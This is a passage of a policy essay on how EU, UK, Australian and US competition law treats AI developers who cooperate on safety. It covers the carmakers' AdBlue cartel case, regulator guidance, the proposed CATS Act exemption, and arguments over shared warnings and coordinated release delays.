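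In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield assessed fourteen forms of AI cooperation, including proposals to redistribute "windfall" profits, against EU competition law. They found significant potential conflicts that researchers had paid little attention to, and suggested ways to reduce them. The Commission's decision against the German carmakers that year made one of those conflicts much more concrete.

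### The German carmakers

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A larger tank lets a car use more AdBlue between refills, but it takes up more space and costs more.

From 2009 to 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss technology for cleaning car exhaust. They agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks, how far a car should travel between refills, and a common estimate of how much AdBlue cars would use, and they exchanged sensitive information about all three. In July 2021, the European Commission found that they had formed a cartel. Each company knew that its competitors would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said the companies had the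 technology to go beyond the legal standards, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

The European Commission treated the carmakers' agreement to limit technical development as a cartel, even though it did not fix prices. According to Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*, the Commission had never done this before. Because the theory was new, the Commission cut every fine by 20 percent. Volkswagen paid €502.3 million after a further reduction for cooperating, and BMW paid €372.8 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021).

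Companies that agree to limit a technology today can hardly expect the discount for novelty. Without it, BMW would have paid

€372.8 million ÷ 0.8 = €466 million.

Daimler avoided a fine because it revealed the cartel to the European Commission. If A, B and C made an agreement and C began to doubt that it was lawful, C would likewise have a strong reason to report it before A or B did.

The Commission also told the carmakers that it had no objection to them standardising the filler neck for the AdBlue tank, discussing the liquid's quality, or jointly developing software to control the dose. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reproduces the press release on the decision.

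By the same reasoning, AI developers A, B and C could probably agree on a format for reporting jailbreaks, or jointly build a filter for dangerous questions about pathogens. Their conduct would be much closer to the carmakers' if they also agreed how strict each company's filter would be, and especially if they agreed that none of them would do more than the law required. An agreement that sets only a minimum is easier to defend, because each company can still offer something safer.

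### Getting comfort from the Commission

Companies in the EU normally have to assess for themselves whether their agreements comply with competition law. Until 2004 they could notify the European Commission and ask for an exemption. The Commission can still issue an informal guidance letter if a question is new or unresolved and important enough to justify one. A letter does not bind national courts or stop a customer from suing, but the Commission would not normally fine a company that relied on it in good faith and had described its plans accurately.

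The Commission issued this kind of letter in April 2020, when makers of generic drugs wanted to coordinate the supply of medicines for intensive care. In July 2025, it issued letters on carmakers' plans to negotiate patent licenses together and on a project to encourage electric equipment in ports. AI developers could ask about a standing system for pathogen warnings, which would raise a new question and has public importance. They would need to describe a real plan, because the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions.

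### Britain's open door

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition law, has gone further for some agreements that serve the public interest. Its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements described what companies can do together and invited them to discuss their plans with it. If they follow its advice and have not withheld important information, the CMA does not expect to take action against them. The Fairtrade Foundation used this open-door policy to ask about long-term purchasing commitments by supermarkets.

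When the CMA assesses agreements that fight climate change, it is willing to count the benefits to everyone in the UK, not only to customers who buy the product. A similar policy would suit AI safety agreements, because epidemics and attacks on power grids also harm people who never use AI. But the CMA limited this approach to climate change, and it has not extended its open-door policy of informal guidance to AI developers.

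The CMA has issued guidance for other sectors. In late 2023, it said it would not prioritize investigations of certain dealings between drug companies whose medicines patients need to take together. In 2026, it explained how universities can cooperate without breaking competition law, according to Osborne Clarke's *Competition* (2026). The CMA could issue similar guidance on AI safety without waiting for Parliament but, like the American review letters, this guidance would not stop customers from suing.

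British ministers can provide stronger protection. They can exclude agreements from the main ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", which also prevents customers from bringing claims under it. In March 2020, they let supermarkets share information about stock and coordinate deliveries, but not exchange prices or costs. Ministers could make a similar order for pathogen warnings, but they would have to decide that the reasons were exceptional. That is easier during a shortage than when a test result points to a possible danger.

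### Authorization in Australia

Australia lets companies apply for permission to do something that might otherwise break competition law. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can authorize even cartel conduct if it is satisfied that the likely public benefit outweighs the likely public harm, including the harm to competition. Authorization protects the companies from legal action by the ACCC and private plaintiffs, as long as they stay within its terms.

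In 1976, an Australian tribunal described "public benefit" broadly, as anything of value to the community generally. The ACCC could therefore weigh a lower risk of an epidemic directly, without A, B and C having to present it as an improvement in their products.

The ACCC publishes the application, consults the public and issues a draft decision before it makes a final one. It can keep confidential details off the public register, as it would need to with instructions for a pathogen test. It normally has six months to decide, three times as long as the 60-day hold, but it can grant interim authorization within days, as it did for Australian supermarkets in March 2020.

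An American exemption like the CATS Act would work quite differently.

| | Australian authorization | CATS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the conduct qualifies | The ACCC, before the companies are protected | The companies at first, then a court if someone sues |
| Main test | Public benefit outweighs public harm | Good faith and an exclusive purpose of reducing a listed risk |
| Weight given to harm to customers | Part of the test | None directly |
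| What the public sees | The application and the reasons for the decision, without confidential details | Nothing, unless the notice of a delay emerges in a lawsuit |
| Speed | Usually months; days for some interim decisions | Immediate for exchanges; for delays, once the companies send a notice |
| Later changes | The ACCC can set an end date and conditions, and can revoke permission if circumstances change materially | No end date; the attorney general can seek an injunction in limited cases |

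The American method is better for an urgent warning, since A could contact B the same afternoon. Australia's method suits a joint delay better, because someone other than the companies decides beforehand whether the safety benefit justifies the harm to customers. The companies would also know their legal position from the start, while under the CATS Act they might wait years for a court to examine their motives.

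The ACCC could combine the two methods by authorizing a standing system for warnings in advance, so that companies would not have to apply each time, and considering any joint delay separately. It can also create a class exemption for a category of conduct, as it did in 2021 for small businesses that bargain collectively. But its permission applies only in Australia, so A, B and C would still need to deal with the Commission and the CMA.

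### What European and British authorities have said about AI safety

The clearest official encouragement in Europe has come from a politician, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. On September 16, 2026, four days after Amodei's essay, she said she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She named no companies and gave no date (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026).

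Von der Leyen's invitation does not protect an agreement to slow down. Article 101 generally exempts conduct only when the law requires it and leaves companies no choice. If companies act on official encouragement, the Commission may reduce their fine, but they have still broken the law. According to Law360, the EU's antitrust chief sounded less enthusiastic than von der Leyen about cooperation between developers, arguing that competition mitigates AI risk.

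The CMA has often written about AI, but mostly about other problems. Its March blog post, *AI and collusion* (2026), discusses how algorithms can affect prices and choice. Its November statement (2026) on Meta's personal AI agent concerns consumer protection. In February, British ministers asked the CMA and 18 other regulators to publish guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, according to MLex's *UK data, competition, financial watchdogs asked to publish AI guidance* (2026).

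Neither the Commission nor the CMA seems to have published guidance in 2025 or 2026 on how competition law applies when AI developers cooperate on safety. Developers' lawyers must therefore extrapolate from the 2023 guidelines and the carmakers' case. They can be fairly confident about sharing a list of fraudulent accounts, but the Commission's first decision on sharing test results for an unreleased model could surprise them, as its decision on AdBlue tanks surprised the carmakers' engineers.

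## Arguments for and against an exemption

People who argue about an AI antitrust exemption often have different exemptions in mind. Congress could protect a developer's report to the government, an exchange of safety information between developers, or an agreement between developers to delay their models. Each needs its own argument, because a good reason to let one developer warn another about a jailbreak may not justify letting several developers keep products off the market. Supporters' most persuasive examples are warnings, but most critics since September 2026 have attacked the proposed slowdown.

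### Reports to the government

Hardly anyone objects to an antitrust exemption for safety reports to government, but there is little reason for one, since a report to CAISI rarely carries antitrust risk. An exemption might reassure a nervous lawyer, but it would not address a developer's fear that officials will restrict its model or leak its trade secrets.

A legal duty to report would change more. Congress could require A to report its pathogen results and tell CAISI to decide for itself which other developers to warn. The results could then reach B and C without any agreement between the companies, so they would not need an exemption. California's reporting law does only part of this.

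One objection is that a duty to report bad results gives developers a reason to run fewer tests. A law could address this by requiring the tests too. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place outside evaluators inside each company, so a developer could not avoid reporting by not testing. A harder objection to answer is that a warning would reach other developers only as quickly as the government acted. If CAISI took two weeks to confirm A's results, B might release its model in the meantime.

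### Exchanges between companies

The best argument for protecting direct exchanges is that they are faster. Schnabel and Crane, writing in Just Security, point out that a researcher may find a risk that also affects other companies' models, and that the companies may have to fix it before attackers notice. But legal review takes time because antitrust analysis depends heavily on the facts, and busy researchers may not bother to ask for it. Schnabel and Crane helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the CATS Act, so they are not neutral.

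Direct contact between companies can also produce information that a report to an agency would not. Felstead argues that joint testing of models can reveal problems that a company's own testers tend to miss. Companies could also tell each other about near misses, which may never become reportable incidents.

Opponents can reply that a one-way warning already carries little risk, and that companies can set up a standing agreement for anything more complicated. An exemption also would not eliminate the need for legal review, since under the CATS Act someone would still have to check that the danger is on the bill's list and that the recipient has internal controls. But a researcher could answer most of those questions from a checklist, whereas judging whether an exchange harms competition in some market takes a lawyer and often an economist.

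Schnabel and Crane would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies but say it would not be enough, because it does not protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law. They are right about the law, but this lack of protection matters less when companies share a jailbreak than when they compare results from unreleased models, because a customer would struggle to show any loss from a shared jailbreak.

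They also warn against waiting, because Congress passed CISA 2015 about 20 months after the agencies' statement on cyber threats, and the next 20 months of AI development will, they expect, bring problems that companies cannot handle alone. This supports starting on legislation before the agencies finish their guidance, but it does not show that the legislation should be an exemption, since a reporting law would take just as long to pass.

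Startups have fewer lawyers and less time to spare for legal reviews, as Just Security notes. They also face less antitrust risk, because two companies with 1 percent of a market each can hardly harm competition in it. That changes if a startup joins an exchange with A, B and C, since joint liability could leave it owing damages on the larger companies' sales. An exemption would then be valuable, provided the startup could meet its conditions without hiring more lawyers. The government could help by publishing a standard form for warnings and a model rule on who may read them.

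Opponents say that companies can already share safety information if they keep the exchange narrow. Miller thinks they have more room to do this than the debate suggests. One expert whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November saw little reason to add exceptions, while accepting that leaving the law alone might deter some useful cooperation. An exemption could also make other exchanges harder. If Congress listed six AI dangers in the exemption, a cautious lawyer might conclude that sharing information about anything else, such as discrimination by a model, had become more suspect. Congress could prevent this by stating that the exemption implies nothing about other exchanges.

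Supporters of an exemption answer that a company's lawyer may approve much less sharing than the law allows. That is likely, though nobody has measured how much sharing this caution prevents.

One argument against an exemption is that it could last too long. Insurers obtained one in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, after the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to them. Congress granted it partly because insurers, especially small ones, wanted to pool records of past claims to help set premiums. Congress did not withdraw the exemption from health insurers until January 2021, and other insurers still have it. The CATS Act has no end date, so its exemption could last as long.

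But an exemption can also become too narrow. CISA 2015 is about 11 years old and already fails to cover much of what AI developers want to share, including A's pathogen results. Congress would need to check whether an AI exemption had left out any dangers, as well as whether companies still needed all of its protection.

**Safety as a cover.** Companies have sometimes used safety claims to harm a competitor. In the early 1970s, a small company, Hydrolevel, sold a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the leading maker of such devices was vice-chairman of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the society's boiler safety code. He helped get the society to issue a letter suggesting that designs like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and his company used the letter to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In *American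 Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

A and B could try something similar by warning other companies that a startup's model is dangerously easy to jailbreak, while knowing that their own models are no better. The CATS Act would not protect them, because they would not be acting in good faith, but the startup could sue only if it found out about the warning. This objection is much weaker when A warns others about its own model, because a company rarely gains customers by telling competitors what is wrong with its product.

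### Agreements to delay

The case for protecting a delay is that a company waiting alone falls behind its competitors. Felstead quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI and wrote that even if one lab wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster.

An example with invented numbers shows how an agreement could help. Suppose A would lose $180 million in profit by holding its model back for 60 days while B and C sold theirs, but only $100 million if all three waited. Suppose also that A expects the wait to save it $120 million, because better safeguards would mean fewer lawsuits over misuse. If A waits alone, its net result is

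$120 million − $180 million = −$60 million.

If all three wait, it is

$120 million − $100 million = +$20 million.

A would therefore agree to a joint hold but would not wait alone. However, the arithmetic would be the same if the $120 million came from a smaller computing bill. A company with no interest in safety might want the agreement just as much, so competitors' need for a joint promise does not show that the promise is good for the public. Someone has to examine what the companies gain from it, and the CATS Act would leave that to a court, if anyone sued.

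In this example, Congress might also solve the problem by making developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. A might then expect waiting to save it $200 million. It would gain $20 million by waiting alone, so it would not need a promise from anyone.

Supporters of a slowdown also have to explain what the companies would do with the time. Amodei wrote in September that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a slowdown that long could be far more valuable than a 60-day hold. But customers would also lose more, and it would be harder to tie the delay to a particular test result.

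Some safety promises go further than delay. In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead explains that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it, and the two could then have an agreement to restrict output. The charter's conditions are so vague that this may never happen. The possibility is still a reason to set a time limit on any exemption for delay, because such an agreement would remove a competitor permanently.

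Opponents of coordinated delay can also use an argument from Amodei. His November essay describes a "race to the top", in which companies adopt safer practices to attract employees and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He accepts that competition can also make companies careless. But if companies compete on safety, an agreement that sets a common pace could weaken the pressure to adopt safer practices as well as the pressure to be careless.

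### The reaction in Washington

On September 15, three days after Amodei's first essay, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, the companies were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

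Ferguson has a point about combining an agreement to slow down with costly regulation. If A, B and C only agreed to slow down, a startup could overtake them. If the law also required every developer to pay for expensive audits, the startup might never catch up, and the three leaders could slow down without losing their position. The CATS Act contains no licensing or audit requirement, so by itself it would not create the barrier Ferguson described. Congress could also limit expensive duties to large companies, as California partly does.

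Two Republican senators rejected an exemption at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing. Ted Cruz accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly and said that if they were about to destroy the world, they should stop. Josh Hawley said "Absolutely not" and asked whether three or four of the most powerful companies in history wanted to "collude together". Politico reported their remarks, and Mark (2026) reposted the item as *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*. Their opposition could matter because the Senate version of the CATS Act went to that committee.

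Cruz's answer works for a company that is in a position to stop alone, but it does not address one that expects its competitors to carry on. Hawley's objection also does not rule out exchanges unrelated to slowing down, although he did not make that distinction himself.

The administration's "moat-digging" charge, which Law360 reported, expresses much the same suspicion as Ferguson's remarks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar concern about Anthropic. He agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. That is a reason for someone outside the industry to set the pace, though it does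 not prove that the slowdown is a bad idea.

Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they object only to exempting safety talks from antitrust law. They also offer a way to structure the talks until Washington provides better leadership.

In April 2025, Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, opposed special treatment for AI companies. She said some technology companies were presenting themselves as so important to national security that enforcers should leave them alone. She called this almost an argument for "a de facto exemption", according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Antitrust Chief Wary of Looser Rules for AI* (2025). MLex's *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms* reported the same position.

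Slater pointed out that the government kept enforcing antitrust law during the Second World War, and that it broke up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s even though AT&T said the country needed its monopoly to fight the Cold War. She credited the breakup with a wave of innovation, including the wireless industry.

The wartime example is less clear than she suggested. In 1942, the Justice Department agreed to postpone antitrust cases that would interfere with war production, and Congress let the head of the War Production Board shield particular conduct from antitrust law after consulting the attorney general. Her general point still holds, because the government could defend the country without exempting whole industries, but the history also supports a limited exemption that an official has to approve.

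Slater rejected a general defense for important companies, which is much broader than protection for a warning about a pathogen. Senator Banks' office quoted a "Gale Slater" in support of the CATS Act. If she is the same person, her two positions are compatible.

### Regulation instead of an exemption

Opponents of an exemption do not agree on what Congress should do instead. Hawley wants binding rules. On the day he rejected an exemption, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Two weeks later, Hawley used a hearing to promote a bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his support for regulation as at odds with much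 of his party and the White House.

A regulator has advantages over a private agreement. It can order every developer to wait, including those that would have refused to join a voluntary hold. It can weigh the harm to customers and publish its reasons. The companies also do not have to promise each other anything, which removes the main antitrust problem.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a regulator would delay the whole industry. In August 2026, he called the idea "a DMV for AI", referring to the US offices that issue driving licenses. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted long waits for testing and approval and said China would not accept the same constraints. Fortune replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

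Sacks's objection is stronger against requiring approval for every model than against a power to stop one dangerous model. It also applies in part to coordinated delay, which Chinese companies would not have to join either. Companies could start a voluntary delay sooner than a regulator could order one, but if the danger is serious enough for three competitors to hold back their new models, the government may also want the power to stop a fourth from releasing one.

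### The Chamber of Commerce panel

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers on how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree that safety requires "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities". The experts could say that existing law is good enough or that companies need "an exemption or guidance".

The Chamber quotes seven replies. Six oppose a statutory exemption, and four of those six see a use for guidance, including business review letters. The seventh would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

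These numbers are not a survey of the profession, because the Chamber chose the contributors itself, describing them as preeminent experts from across the political spectrum. It attached no names to the replies, so readers can't check whether any of the experts advise AI companies. The Chamber also does not say how many people answered. The second option combined exemptions with guidance, so only the written replies show which of the two an expert wanted.

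The experts disagreed about the law. One thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that this would invite agencies and courts to excuse harm to competition because of safety benefits, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. If the second expert is right, agency guidance could do little to protect an agreement to delay models, because the agencies could not promise that courts would consider the companies' main justification.

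That expert still preferred guidance to a statute, because technology might make a statute obsolete and agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. For a company's lawyer, though, easy withdrawal is one of the main weaknesses of guidance. Another expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not keep the public safe.

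The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating rollouts, so the panel says little about reports to the government. The Chamber also did not ask about simply exchanging information on jailbreaks or suspicious accounts. An expert could oppose an exemption for slowing rollouts but support one for sharing warnings.

### What safeguards could fix

Congress could answer some of these objections by attaching conditions to an exemption, such as an end date, public notice and a government presence, each of which would solve a different problem.

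If an exemption ended after, say, four years, Congress would have to decide whether companies still need it. This would help prevent a repeat of the insurance exemption. But an end date would not stop an unjustified delay in the first year, and a short deadline could make companies reluctant to set up long-term exchanges. An end date therefore makes more sense for delays than for warnings, which companies will probably need as long as models have dangerous abilities.

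**Public notice.** The CATS Act would keep notices of delays secret. Congress could require the companies to publish their names, the kind of model, the general reason and the planned end date, while keeping the test details confidential. Customers and state attorneys general could then challenge a doubtful agreement, and a startup would know that its larger competitors were delaying. Publication would not reduce what customers lose by waiting. Publishing individual warnings also makes little sense, since notice of a jailbreak could alert attackers before anyone had fixed it. Publishing an annual count of exchanges would be safer.

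A government official could sit in on companies' safety discussions, keep them from discussing prices, and make a record for a later court. This would help address the concern that companies will use safety as a cover for collusion. But an official who only watches cannot stop a bad agreement, and one who wants American companies to stay ahead of China may not try. Requiring an official on every call would also slow down the urgent warnings that supporters of an exemption want to protect.

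None of these conditions requires anyone to weigh the safety benefit against the harm to customers. To require this, Congress would have to give the decision to an official or a court, as it did in the 2006 pandemic law and section 708. Approval would take longer, but Congress could allow a short emergency hold while the official decides. For example, the companies could begin a hold as soon as they received A's pathogen results, but it would expire after 14 days unless the attorney general approved the remaining 46.

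### Comparing the options

| Option | Reports to government | Exchanges between companies | Coordinated delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Already low risk | Often lawful, but lawyers may be cautious | High risk | Useful warnings may arrive late or not at all |
| Agency guidance | Could confirm that the risk is low | Makes a federal case less likely | Helps little | Does not bind states or private plaintiffs, and agencies can withdraw it |
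| Exemption for information only | Adds little | Protects companies that meet the conditions | No protection | Companies may use it to exchange product plans |
| Exemption that includes delay | Adds little | Same as above | Protects companies that meet the conditions | Customers may lose more than safety gains |
| Legal duty to report | Makes reports compulsory | No protection, but the government can pass on warnings | No protection, but officials learn of dangers earlier | Depends on officials who can judge the reports and act quickly |

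Congress and the agencies could combine several of these options. The agencies could publish guidance without waiting for Congress, starting with the easiest cases, such as lists of fraudulent accounts. A duty to report would get A's results to the government even if A wanted to keep them secret, and an exemption for sharing information would let A warn B and C without waiting for officials.

An exemption for sharing information would also avoid much of the criticism from Washington, which was a response to proposals to slow development. Exchanging jailbreaks gives the leading companies little protection from competition by startups, especially if startups can join the exchange.

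The CATS Act covers both exchanges of safety information and agreements between companies on delays, so a senator who wants to protect warnings also has to accept secret notices and delays that nobody has approved. Congress could instead pass the clause on exchanges separately, with fairly light conditions, while it decides whether companies should be able to agree on delays at all and, if so, who would have to approve them.
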